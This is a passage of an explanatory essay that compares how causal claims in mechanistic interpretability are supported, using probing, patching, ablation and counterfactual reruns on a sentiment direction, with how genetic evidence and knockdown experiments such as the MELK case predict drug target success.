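# Evidence standards for causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, with lessons from drug target validation

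## What an interpretability finding is and what makes it causal

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design the training process, but they don't write the methods a network learns from it. Researchers try to recover those methods by examining the network's internal parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success, by which a researcher understands how a network makes decisions if knowing its mechanisms allows them to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

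A typical finding links part of a network to a behaviour with a verb, as in "this part represents sentiment" or "this part detects names". Such verbs imply a causal claim, but the experiment behind them often supports something weaker. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this problem. In the first, researchers could decode some information from a network's internals and were tempted to conclude that the network uses it. In the second, experiments showed that a part matters for a behaviour but not what the part does.

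Drug developers face the same gap. A drug target is the molecule, usually a protein, through which developers intend a drug to act on a disease. Patients may have more of a protein than healthy people do, but blocking it may not help them, and the decisive test comes late, in trials on people. According to the American Liver Foundation's *Phases, Benefits and Risks of Clinical Trials*, phase 1 tests a treatment's safety and dosage in 20 to 80 people, phase 2 evaluates its safety and effectiveness in 100 to 300, and phase 3 compares it with the standard treatment or a placebo in 1,000 to 3,000. UMass Chan Medical School's *What are the different phases of clinical trials?* summarises phase II as "Does it work?" and phase III as "Is it better?" Because drug programmes end in approval or failure, researchers have been able to count which kinds of early evidence tended to precede success. Interpretability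 has no comparable tally so far, so lessons from medicine apply to it only by analogy.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and blocks of neurons transform the information at each position separately. Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

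An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position while it processes an input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, whose account of causal claims this section follows and in one place disputes, write the whole computation as a chain:

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}) \ \text{ for } l = 1, \dots, L, \qquad y = a^{(L)}$$

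Here $x$ is the input, $f^{(l)}$ is the function that layer $l$ applies, and $y$ is the output. If a researcher overwrites the activation at layer 5, layers 1 to 4 stay the same, and the network can compute layer 6 onwards from the new value.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, so researchers began to look for units that span several neurons. A direction is a vector in the space of activations. Researchers often propose that a direction represents a concept, and measure how much of the concept an activation contains by projecting the activation onto that direction. A feature is a direction or unit that supposedly corresponds to one property of the input or the computation. Joshi and colleagues list four uses of the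 word, for single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and the nodes of a circuit.

The learned dictionary usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. A circuit is a set of connected components thought to carry out one behaviour.

Researchers support claims about these objects with five kinds of evidence. Probing means training a simple classifier, the probe, to predict a property from activations. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations and observing the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a sampled value. Patching replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another, usually one that differs in a single respect. Replication means testing a finding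 again on new prompts, with another method or in another model.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Association is about which things go together, intervention is about what happens if someone changes a variable, and counterfactuals are about how a single past case would have gone had one thing been different. Joshi and colleagues apply this scheme to interpretability with the rule that evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. The wording of many published claims strains this rule.

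A direction for sentiment is a good test case because Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied it with nearly every kind of experiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. They wrote template film reviews with positive or negative adjectives and derived a direction from the activations in five ways. The simplest subtracts the average activation on negative adjectives from the average on positive ones. Another takes the weights of a linear probe. The most elaborate, distributed alignment search, searches for the direction along which patching most changes the model's answer. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 73% and 99%, where 100% means an identical direction. None had a similarity above 2.4% with a random direction.

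Let $v$ be such a direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ an activation at the chosen layer. The projection $v \cdot h$ is then a single number, the sentiment score. With $c$ for the sentiment of the text, the associational claim is

$$p(c \mid v \cdot h) \neq p(c)$$

In words, knowing the score improves a guess about the sentiment. Tigges and colleagues took tokens with extreme scores from ordinary web text and had GPT-4 label them positive or negative. The labels matched the scores 78% to 89% of the time, depending on how they derived the direction. A researcher may conclude from this that sentiment is decodable from this layer, but not that the model uses the score. Decodability may not even depend on what the model learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that sentiment probes on the language model BERT beat random guessing at every layer but did not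 do detectably better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights.

At the level of intervention, the researcher sets the activation to a value of their own choosing, $\tilde{h}$, and lets the later layers run. Pearl's notation for this is "do". The claim compares two distributions of the model's output $y$:

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \neq p(y)$$

The three ways of intervening on a direction differ only in $\tilde{h}$. Steering uses $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation to zero uses $\tilde{h} = h - (v \cdot h)v$, which sets the score to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Patching along the direction uses $\tilde{h} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)v$, which replaces the score with the one from another input's activation $h'$.

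Tigges and colleagues tested a sentiment direction by patching, ablation and steering. For patching, they built 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews with human labels, and kept only phrases that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly. Swapping the score along this direction in a single layer flipped the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, against 0.6% for a random direction. Ablating the direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the same kind of task. When they steered GPT-2 small with increasingly negative multiples of the direction, its continuations of an enthusiastic review became more negative in tone. These results support the claim that intervening on this direction changes the model's answer, on average, on prompts like those tested. They do not show that the direction is *the* sentiment mechanism, or that the effect would hold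 on other kinds of text.

The direction from distributed alignment search flipped 53.5% of answers, while the other four, though geometrically similar, flipped between 12% and 17%. The probe's direction classified tokens best, at 89%, but flipped 16.8% of answers. The comparison is rough because the classification figures come from GPT-2 small and the flip rates from the best layer of Pythia-1.4b, and because distributed alignment search optimises for patching. Still, ranking the directions by how well they classify sentiment would have put the one that flipped the most answers second.

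The counterfactual version concerns one review, $x_0$, which the model called positive. Would it have said "negative" had the score been that of a hostile review? Joshi and colleagues write the answer as

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$$

that is, the output for $x_0$ itself with $\tilde{h}$ in place of $h$. If that output is "negative", the researcher may say that the change would have reversed the verdict on this review. Nothing follows yet about the next review.

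### What exactly the experiment measures

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question being asked. "Does this direction matter for sentiment?" has no estimand until someone says which inputs, which interventions and which measure of the output are at issue. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, spells one out for patching. Take a clean prompt and a corrupted one, for example a favourable review and its hostile twin. Let $g$ be some measure of behaviour, such as the logit for "Positive" minus the logit for "Negative". Run the corrupted prompt with one activation copied from the clean run, and compute

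$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. If the clean prompt gives 3, the corrupted prompt gives −1 and the patched run gives 1, then $\Delta = 2/4$, and the patch has restored half of the behaviour. The estimand is the average of $\Delta$ over a stated population of prompts and interventions. Change the population and the claim changes with it, even if the code stays the same.

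Identification means showing that the evidence and stated assumptions leave only one answer, or one class of answers that no available experiment could distinguish. More data of the same kind does not help if several answers would fit it equally well.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it weakens or eliminates the behaviour. It is sufficient if it produces the behaviour on its own or when inserted. A component can easily be sufficient without being necessary, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small network as an example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1. If $B$ is set to zero, $Y$ still equals $X$, so $A$ is sufficient. By symmetry, $B$ is sufficient too. Neither is necessary, because $Y$ still equals $X$ when only one of them is removed.

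Suppose a researcher looks for the circuit behind this behaviour by ablating everything outside each candidate. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass with a perfect score, and preferring the smallest leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. A new kind of intervention rules out both. If the researcher forces $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it doesn't include $A$. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the redundant paths, which is why so many circuit claims stay unidentified even when every measurement behind them is correct.

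### What rerunning the network settles

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision." They base this on Pearl's three-step method for answering a counterfactual. Abduction means inferring the background conditions of the case from what happened. Action means changing the variable in question. Prediction means working out what would have followed under the same background conditions. They argue that standard patching performs only the action step, because researchers lack a structural model, which is a set of equations describing how each variable depends on the others.

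This is right for a patient. Someone who took a drug and recovered cannot go back and not take it, and no doctor can list everything about that person's body that influenced the recovery, so trials compare groups and yield average effects. A network's forward pass, the run from input to logits, is different. Asiaee treats the network as a structural model whose equations are its own layers and whose only outside influence is the input. Nothing inside it is random, so the same input with the same intervention always gives the same logits. The structural model that Joshi and colleagues find missing is the network's code and weights. Abduction requires no inference either, because the background condition is the input $x_0$, which the researcher already has.

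To test the counterfactual, the experimenter runs the model on the favourable review and stores the logits. The experimenter then runs it again on the same review, overwrites the sentiment score at the chosen layer, lets the later layers recompute, and compares the logits. If the answer flips, the counterfactual is true for that review and replacement value. The 53.5% that Tigges and colleagues report is a tally of 460 such counterfactuals, each checked separately. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), a study of causal reasoning in language models, makes the general point that counterfactual reasoning reduces to interventional reasoning when there are no hidden states to infer. Biologists rely on the same fact when they test prediction methods on simulated cells. *scCBGM* (2026) gets its true counterfactuals by running a known simulation twice with the same noise and one concept changed.

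This helps most with claims of necessity. Joshi and colleagues treat these as counterfactual claims that ablating a component would have changed the output for a specific input, which one rerun per input can test. But a component can carry the signal even when ablating it doesn't change the output, as $A$ does in the two-node network when $X = 1$.

The argument covers logits. Generated text involves a further step, in which the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and the draw is a background condition like any other. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the draw explicit by adding a random number $U_w$ to the logit $\ell_w$ of every token $w$ and choosing the token with the largest sum:

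$$w_t = \arg\max_w \left( \ell_w + U_w \right)$$

If researchers save the random numbers used in sampling, edit the model, and rerun it with the same numbers, they get the text the edited model would have written on that occasion. If the numbers are lost, researchers can infer plausible ones from the text, but only by assuming how the sampler works. This assumption matters because two samplers can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose the model outputs "good" with probability 0.5 and "bad" otherwise, and an intervention lowers the probability of "good" to 0.4. One sampler draws a number between 0 and 1, outputs "good" if the number is below the probability of "good", and reuses the number in the rerun. A run that produced "good" then switches to "bad" with probability 0.2. If the rerun draws a new number instead, the probability is 0.6. Researchers who run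 their own sampler and save its random seed don't need to make this assumption.

Commercial services can return different outputs for identical requests. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that the number of requests a server processes together varies with the load, and that this changes the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that removes this variation, even with random sampling, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

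The claim that counterfactuals are unverifiable is therefore too strong if it is about activations. It is more defensible if it is about unseen examples or concepts. One version of the abstract of *Position* explains counterfactuals as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples, which no rerun on $x_0$ can verify. A counterfactual can also be about a concept, such as sentiment in "Had the model taken the review to be hostile, it would have answered differently." The rerun changed a number, $v \cdot h$. Someone still has to show that this number is the model's sentiment variable, and the network's code contains no equation for sentiment that could settle the question.

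Replacing the score from "This movie was great" with the score from "This movie was terrible" may change the model's representation of the reviewer's opinion, the tone of the vocabulary, or which word the model is about to produce. All three explanations predict that the output will flip, so testing a thousand more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between them. The replacement value can also put the network in a state that no real text would produce, a concern Tigges and colleagues raise about their own steering experiment. The rerun would then show exactly how the network behaves, but only in that artificial state.

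Researchers can separate the rival accounts by testing inputs on which they predict different results. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method will recover them separately. Tigges and colleagues ran a small test on 27 examples with negation, such as "Don't doubt it". If the score followed vocabulary alone, "doubt" would stay negative. Between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small, the score at the negated word changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method, which counts against the vocabulary account but not against the other two. Unwanted effects are also informative. Ravfogel and colleagues compared texts before and after several common interventions, with the random numbers held fixed, and found that edits aimed at gender also altered completions that had nothing to do with gender. The gender label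 was therefore wrong, or at least too narrow, even though the effect of each edit on each text was certain.

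## Which evidence for a drug target predicts clinical success

Drug developers may choose a target because patients have more of a protein, because blocking it helps mice, or because people born with an altered version of its gene are more or less likely to get the disease. Researchers have compared the last kind of evidence, genetic evidence, with the outcomes of drug programmes more thoroughly than the other two.

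Genetic evidence comes mainly from Mendelian diseases and genome-wide association studies (GWAS). A Mendelian disease results from a change in a single gene, so researchers usually know which gene is responsible. For common diseases, they use GWAS, which compare the DNA of many people across the whole genome to find variants, or differences in the DNA sequence, that are more common in people with the disease. A GWAS identifies a region that may contain several genes, and researchers still have to work out which of them the variant affects.

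### Computing relative success

Relative success is the success rate of programmes with a given kind of evidence divided by the success rate of programmes without it. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, calculate it from four counts. Let $N$ be the number of programmes that reached a given phase and $X$ the number that went on to succeed. The subscript $G$ marks programmes with genetic support and $\bar{G}$ those without. Then

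$$RS = \frac{X_G / N_G}{X_{\bar{G}} / N_{\bar{G}}}$$

A value of 1 means that supported programmes succeed as often as the rest. The estimate for the whole path from phase I to a marketed drug is 2.6.

The ratio alone doesn't tell a developer how often supported programmes succeed. That also depends on the overall success rate, which is about 10%, and on the share of programmes with genetic support, which is 7.3% in these data. If $q$ is the success rate without support, then

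$$0.073 \times 2.6q + 0.927 \times q = 0.10$$

This gives $q \approx 0.09$, so supported programmes succeed about 23% of the time. Applied to 1,000 programmes, the rates work out as follows.

| | Succeed | Fail | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With genetic support | 17 | 56 | 73 | 23% |
| Without genetic support | 83 | 844 | 927 | 9% |
| All programmes | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

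Programmes with genetic support succeed more than twice as often as those without it, but roughly three in four still fail. The table has 83 successes without genetic support, so a company that rejected every unsupported target would lose most of its drugs. The 7.3% share includes programmes that never reached human trials. Excluding them lowers it to 6.9% (1,155 of 16,808), which barely changes the result.

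### The 2024 estimate in detail

Minikel and colleagues took single-drug programmes added since 2000 to Citeline Pharmaprojects, a commercial database of drug development. They grouped the programmes by target and indication, the disease that a drug is for, which gave 29,476 target–indication pairs. They then collected 81,939 links between genes and traits from genetic databases. A target–indication pair had genetic support if its target gene was linked to a trait with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the indication, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on a standard medical vocabulary. Of the 29,476 pairs, 2,166 had genetic support.

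Minikel and colleagues found that relative success was above 2 for every source of inherited genetic evidence they examined. It was highest, at 3.7, for OMIM, a catalogue of Mendelian diseases and their genes. They checked whether OMIM ranked highest because drugs for rare diseases succeed more often, and found that this did not explain the result. They attribute part of the gap between OMIM and other sources to confidence about which gene is responsible. For GWAS findings, they used a locus-to-gene score, a machine-learning estimate of which gene in a region is responsible. Relative success rose as they required the chosen gene to have a larger share of the region's total score.

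The size of the genetic effect made no detectable difference to how well genetic evidence predicted clinical success (P = 0.90 for measured traits such as cholesterol and 0.57 for diseases). The rarity of the variant and the year of its discovery made no clear difference either.

Supported programmes had the greatest advantage in phases II and III. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, list the 2024 ratios as 1.08 from phase I to II, 1.57 from phase II to III, and 1.28 from phase III to approval. Phases II and III test whether a drug works, so knowledge of the disease's causes ought to help most there. If supported programmes merely had more money or better managers, they would probably have had a clearer advantage in phase I too.

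The three ratios multiply to about 2.2, which is lower than the overall ratio of 2.6. The two figures would match if every programme had finished, but analysts have to leave out programmes whose outcome is still open. A programme now in phase III counts as a success in the two earlier comparisons but is excluded from the overall one.

These figures describe targets that developers had already taken into trials. Picking a target from a list of genes is much harder, as Minikel and colleagues show with type 2 diabetes. Of 19 genes linked to Mendelian forms of diabetes, 4 (21%) are targets of marketed drugs for type 2 diabetes. Of 217 genes from GWAS before 2020, only 1 (0.46%) is the target of such a drug and lacks Mendelian evidence. Two large studies since then added 645 genes, of which 2 (0.31%) are targets. Many of the remaining genes may be untested rather than useless, because across all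 diseases developers had clinically explored only 1.1% of gene–disease combinations with genetic support.

Using genetic evidence to rank all genes gives a similarly modest benefit. *Integration of genetic evidence to identify approved drug targets* (Moix, Sadler and Kutalik, 2026) ranked genes for 30 diseases and other traits and checked where known drug targets fell. With GWAS evidence alone, the targets ranked on average 652 places higher than expected by chance, or 3.4% of the list. The best way of combining four kinds of genetic evidence added another 2.9%.

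### A decade of replications

Nelson, Tipney and colleagues (2015) made the first count of this kind in *The support of human genetic evidence for approved drug indications*. Among well-studied diseases, 2.0% of preclinical drug mechanisms had direct genetic support, compared with 8.2% of the mechanisms of approved drugs. The share would rise like this if programmes with genetic support dropped out less often. The researchers estimated that selecting genetically supported targets could double the success rate.

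Their data ended in 2013, so later trials could test the result on new data. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, kept the original genetic labels and checked which of the pairs in clinical development in 2013 had advanced by 2018. Pairs with Mendelian evidence were more likely to move from phase II to III, while pairs with GWAS evidence were less likely to. The other GWAS estimates from this test and from two further sets of new data were compatible with no effect. In the full dataset, GWAS evidence did have a positive effect. This effect was close to the Mendelian one when King and colleagues kept only variants closely tied to a probably damaging change, such as one that alters the protein.

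The test on later trials also addresses reverse causation. OMIM's curators might link a gene to a disease partly because a drug targeting that gene already treats the disease, which would make the catalogue look predictive. But trial results from after 2013 can't have influenced entries made before then. The Mendelian effect also remained when King and colleagues excluded targets that already had an approved drug for a similar disease. Larger datasets have since shown a clear GWAS effect, but only in retrospective analyses.

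The ct-validation project is open software for repeating such analyses. With the 2024 data converted to a different disease vocabulary, Kostiuk and colleagues obtained an overall relative success of 2.63. They then swapped the data sources one at a time. A single, well-curated open database of trials gave 2.92, compared with 2.65 for the commercial one. Pooling several open sources of trial data reduced the figure to 1.52. Switching the source of genetic evidence changed the estimate by only 5% to 11%.

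Part of the drop is arithmetic, because 36% of pairs counted as successes in the pooled data, compared with 14% before. If 36% of unsupported programmes succeed, even perfect evidence can't have a relative success above $1/0.36 \approx 2.8$. But the ranking of the evidence also changed. In the commercial trial data, relative success was 4.39 for ClinVar, a database of disease-causing variants, and 1.94 for a catalogue of GWAS results. In the pooled data, it was 1.18 for ClinVar and 1.64 for GWAS. A poor record of outcomes can therefore reverse the ranking, which matters for anyone building a similar tally for interpretability.

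Paterson (2026), in *Human genetic evidence is associated with drug approval across therapeutic areas*, analysed 26,278 target–disease pairs from open databases. She compared approved pairs with those that had reached only phase 1 or 2, and reports a 3.25-fold enrichment. This is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of success rates. Her totals imply 226 approvals among 1,659 supported pairs and 1,138 among 24,619 unsupported pairs. The two measures are then

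$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{226/1433}{1138/23481} \approx 3.25, \qquad \text{rate ratio} = \frac{226/1659}{1138/24619} \approx 2.9$$

The odds ratio compares approvals per non-approval between groups, while the rate ratio compares approvals per pair. Only the rate ratio can be compared with the 2.6, and the comparison is rough because Paterson left out pairs in phase 3 and counted some ongoing programmes as unapproved.

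Paterson's pairs involve only 1,434 genes, and a popular target can appear dozens of times. When she counted each gene once, the odds ratio fell to 2.79 overall, and from 6.72 to 2.71 in cancer. She found no enrichment in psychiatric disorders or rare diseases. She suspects that developers already choose most rare-disease targets on genetic grounds, which would make the unsupported targets an unusual comparison group.

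Paterson also trained models to predict approval from six types of evidence. A score for how much the scientific literature links a target to a disease predicted approval almost as well as all six types combined. This result is probably misleading, because publications accumulate after a drug succeeds and the scores are undated. Genetic evidence may have a milder form of the same problem. Her odds ratio for genetic support was 3.51 for approvals after 2015, which she considers credible because genetic support is unlikely to change after approval. However, Minikel and colleagues found that most of the genetic support for drug programmes was discovered in retrospect, and Paterson's genetic data date from 2024.

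### Finding the right gene

If relative success rises with confidence in the gene, better methods for identifying the gene should produce better targets. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 992 pairs in which the drug's target lay near a GWAS finding for the same disease. It compared three ways of choosing the gene. The simplest takes the gene nearest to the variant with the strongest association. The other two are the locus-to-gene score and expression colocalisation, which checks whether the variant behind the disease association also changes how active a nearby gene is.

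The odds ratio for approval was 3.76 for the nearest gene and 3.40 for the locus-to-gene score, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. For expression colocalisation it was 0.90, with an uncertainty range of 0.53 to 1.53, so the method did not detectably predict approval. It selected 34 targets that were not the nearest gene, and only one of them led to a marketed drug.

An earlier study from the drug company Sanofi, *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets...* (Lessard, Chao and colleagues, 2024), supports more elaborate methods. It ranked genes by combining several kinds of evidence. Targets in the top rank had 2.58 times the approval rate of the comparison group, against 1.75 times for targets chosen as the nearest gene. Much of this advantage may come from evidence that the leading variant probably damages the gene's protein, which can put a gene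 in the top rank and had a ratio of 2.84 on its own. Maps of which stretches of DNA regulate which genes also helped, with a ratio of 2.06, but colocalisation with gene activity or protein levels had a ratio of only 1.57.

The Open Targets consortium has since improved its locus-to-gene score. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version is better than the nearest-gene rule at recovering genes already known to be responsible, although it chooses the nearest gene 81% of the time. Agreement with known genes can't show whether its other choices make better drug targets, especially as some of the known genes came from drugs in advanced trials.

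The studies agree more closely about variants that change the protein itself. In Ji and colleagues' data, the nearest gene had an odds ratio of 6.32 when the lead variant was in a protein-coding sequence and 2.98 otherwise. Tsepilov and colleagues obtained 6.0 for protein-altering variants and 3.1 for others. They found no significant advantage for variants with large effects, which matches the 2024 analysis.

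They also found a higher odds ratio for genes linked to at most five diseases (4.8) than for genes linked to ten or more (3.0), and the targets of trials that stopped for safety reasons tended to have many links. Similarly, King and colleagues had found that a target whose only genetic links are to very different diseases does worse than a target with no genetic links. Tsepilov and colleagues required both a protein-altering variant and links to between two and five areas of medicine, and obtained a relative success of 4.8. They seem to have derived this rule from the same approvals they tested it on, so it will probably do less well on new drugs.

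### Other kinds of evidence

AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010. *Assessing drug target suitability using TargetMine* (Chen, Yogo and colleagues, 2019) reports that 73% of the phase II projects with a genetic link between target and disease were active or successful, compared with 43% of the others. The ratio of 1.7 for this single phase is close to the 1.57 from the industry-wide data. The count is generous, though, because it includes active projects, which could still fail.

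*At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Bio-IT World, 2014) reports another figure from the review. In 40% of the projects that closed because the drug did not work well enough, the teams said they had lacked clear data linking the target to the disease or access to a well-validated animal model. This figure is harder to interpret because one can't calculate a relative success rate without knowing how many successful teams had lacked the same things.

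The predictive value of animal experiments is hard to measure because almost every drug candidate goes through them before human trials, which leaves no untested group for comparison. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which about half of animal-tested treatments reached human studies and about 5% won approval. That yield is low, but treatments chosen without animal tests might have done worse.

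The letter's signatories also cite an industry analysis of toxicity. People showed a toxic effect in 43% of cases where animals did, and showed none in 86% of cases where animals showed none. Several of the signatories belong to organisations that oppose animal testing. Toxicity is also a separate question from whether a drug works. Experiments on human cells have failed too, as with the cancer target MELK. The literature shows that the value of animal and cell experiments is much harder to quantify, but not that they are worthless.

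### What the ratios leave out

All these analyses look back at targets that companies had already chosen, rarely because of genetic evidence. The programmes that did begin because of genetic evidence mostly concerned Mendelian diseases. Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from a genetic discovery to the first trial of a drug based on it, and 21 years to approval, so it will take a long time to learn how well companies do when they select targets by genetics from the start.

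The ratios also cover only targets that reached trials. Genes that no company has pursued may be harder to target with drugs. For example, some would need a drug that increases a protein's activity, which can be harder than blocking it.

Finally, the 2024 analysis does not account for whether a drug changes its target in the right direction. If a gene's loss causes a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein should make patients worse, yet the pair of target and disease still counts as genetically supported. Lessard and colleagues used genetic data to predict whether a drug should block or boost its target. Predictions based on gene activity or protein levels matched 73% of drugs in phase II or beyond and 85% to 94% of approved ones. This suggests that drugs acting in the wrong direction fail more often, and that a measure of genetic support that included direction would better predict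 clinical success.

### Why genetic evidence predicts

If people with heart disease have more of a certain protein, the protein may cause the disease, the disease may raise the protein level, or something else, such as smoking, may do both. Daghlas and Gill (2023), in *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, explain why a genetic association is less ambiguous. Parents pass on variants at random, much as a trial assigns people to its arms, which makes the association a natural experiment. Once researchers have accounted for ancestry, people who inherit a variant should not differ systematically in diet or smoking from those who don't. The variant is present from conception, so the disease can't have caused it. Researchers can also observe the variant's effect in people, on the disease itself.

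The gene *PCSK9* is the standard example of a drug target supported by human genetics. People who carry variants that damage it have lower LDL cholesterol and less coronary artery disease. Doctors also examined a patient with no working copy of the gene and found no major health problems, which suggested that blocking the protein would be safe. In later trials, drugs that block the protein lowered cholesterol and prevented coronary disease.

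Researchers can turn such an experiment into an estimate, a method known as Mendelian randomisation. If a variant changes the level of a protein by $\beta_P$ and the risk of disease by $\beta_D$, the effect of the protein on the disease is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\beta_D}{\beta_P}$$

This requires that the variant affects the protein, that nothing else influences both the variant and the disease, and that the variant affects the disease only through that protein. The last assumption often fails. Lessard and colleagues note that variants that alter gene activity often do so for several neighbouring genes, which may be one reason expression evidence predicts clinical success poorly. A variant inside a gene's protein-coding sequence is more likely to act through that protein alone.

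The formula also helps explain why the size of the genetic effect doesn't predict success. A variant may have little effect on the disease ($\beta_D$) because it hardly changes the protein ($\beta_P$). If it lowers the protein's activity by 2% and the risk of disease by 1%, a drug that blocks most of the protein could still have a large effect.

GWAS also have a statistical advantage. They test the whole genome at once and accept an association only if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5 times in 100 million. Suppose instead that an experiment tests 20,000 genes, of which 100 matter, and that it detects 80% of the real targets with the usual false-positive rate of 5%. It would find 80 real targets and 995 false ones, so only 7% of its positive results would be correct. Using the GWAS threshold would remove almost all false positives due to chance, but the experiment would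 need far more data to detect the real targets. A real association can still lead researchers to the wrong gene.

Hingorani and colleagues built a model of this kind in *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* (2019). They concluded that the industry's actual success rate was only slightly higher than picking targets at random would produce. They also estimated that choosing targets using GWAS instead of preclinical experiments would reverse the odds of failure in late-stage trials.

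Experiments on neural networks share some of the advantages of genetic evidence. A researcher who ablates a component decides when to do it, so neither the behaviour nor a hidden third factor can have caused the ablation. The experiment also takes place in the network of interest, whereas a drug developer may have to use a mouse. Two weaknesses of genetic evidence also apply. The intervention may change the output by a route the researcher didn't intend, as when a variant acts through a neighbouring gene. The measured output, such as a difference in logits on template prompts, may also be a poor substitute for the behaviour that matters. Probe results lack the protection that random inheritance gives, and are closer to the finding that patients have more of a protein.

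## The MELK case: when knockdown experiments pointed to the wrong target

Besides measuring protein levels in patients, cancer researchers can grow tumour cells in a dish and disrupt one gene at a time. For over a decade, laboratories found that cancer cells stopped growing when a protein called MELK was reduced or blocked, and a company took a MELK inhibitor into trials. When researchers later removed MELK entirely, the cells grew normally.

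### The evidence for MELK

MELK (maternal embryonic leucine zipper kinase) is an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer* (Settleman, Sawyers and Hunter, 2018) counted 33 papers that supported MELK as a cancer target. Of these, 20 reported raised levels of MELK in tumours and 15 linked high levels to a poor prognosis. In 23 papers, researchers slowed cancer growth with RNA interference, and in 19 they did so with an inhibitor, a small molecule that blocks the enzyme.

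A cell makes protein from temporary RNA copies of a gene. In RNA interference, researchers add a short RNA with a matching sequence, which causes the cell to destroy those copies. The cell then makes less of the protein, but usually still some, so biologists call this a knockdown. The short RNA can also cause the cell to destroy copies of unrelated genes, which is called an off-target effect.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *MELK is an oncogenic kinase essential for mitotic progression*, found that MELK's RNA was about eight times as abundant in 392 breast tumours as in 61 samples of normal breast tissue. Levels were highest in basal-like breast cancer, an aggressive type that usually lacks the receptors that existing targeted drugs act on. Knocking MELK down strongly impaired growth in all six basal-like cell lines they tested, but had no obvious effect in five lines from luminal breast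 cancer, which has less MELK. Mice without the gene developed normally, which suggested that a drug against MELK would be safe.

They also ran a rescue experiment, which tests whether restoring the target restores the behaviour. They gave the cells an extra MELK gene with small changes in its sequence, so that it produced the same protein but no longer matched the interfering RNA. Growth recovered, but not when the extra gene produced a version of MELK that couldn't work as an enzyme. If the RNA had stopped growth only by suppressing some other gene, restoring MELK should have made no difference.

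Results with the inhibitor OTS167 seemed to support the knockdown findings. In *Development of an orally-administrative MELK-targeting inhibitor*, Chung, Suzuki and colleagues (2012) reported that halving cell growth took between 2.3 and 6.7 nanomolar (nM) of the drug in four cancer lines with high levels of MELK, and 97 nM in a line with hardly any. They took this gap as a clear sign that the drug worked through MELK. But the line with little MELK came from a different cancer and must have differed from the others in many other ways. According to *MELK—a conserved kinase*, the first human trial of OTS167 began at the University of Chicago in August 2013.

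### Cells without MELK

In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) used CRISPR to study how the loss of MELK affects tumours. CRISPR acts on the gene itself. A guide RNA leads the enzyme Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, and Cas9 cuts it. The cell often repairs the cut with an error that disables the gene, which is called a knockout.

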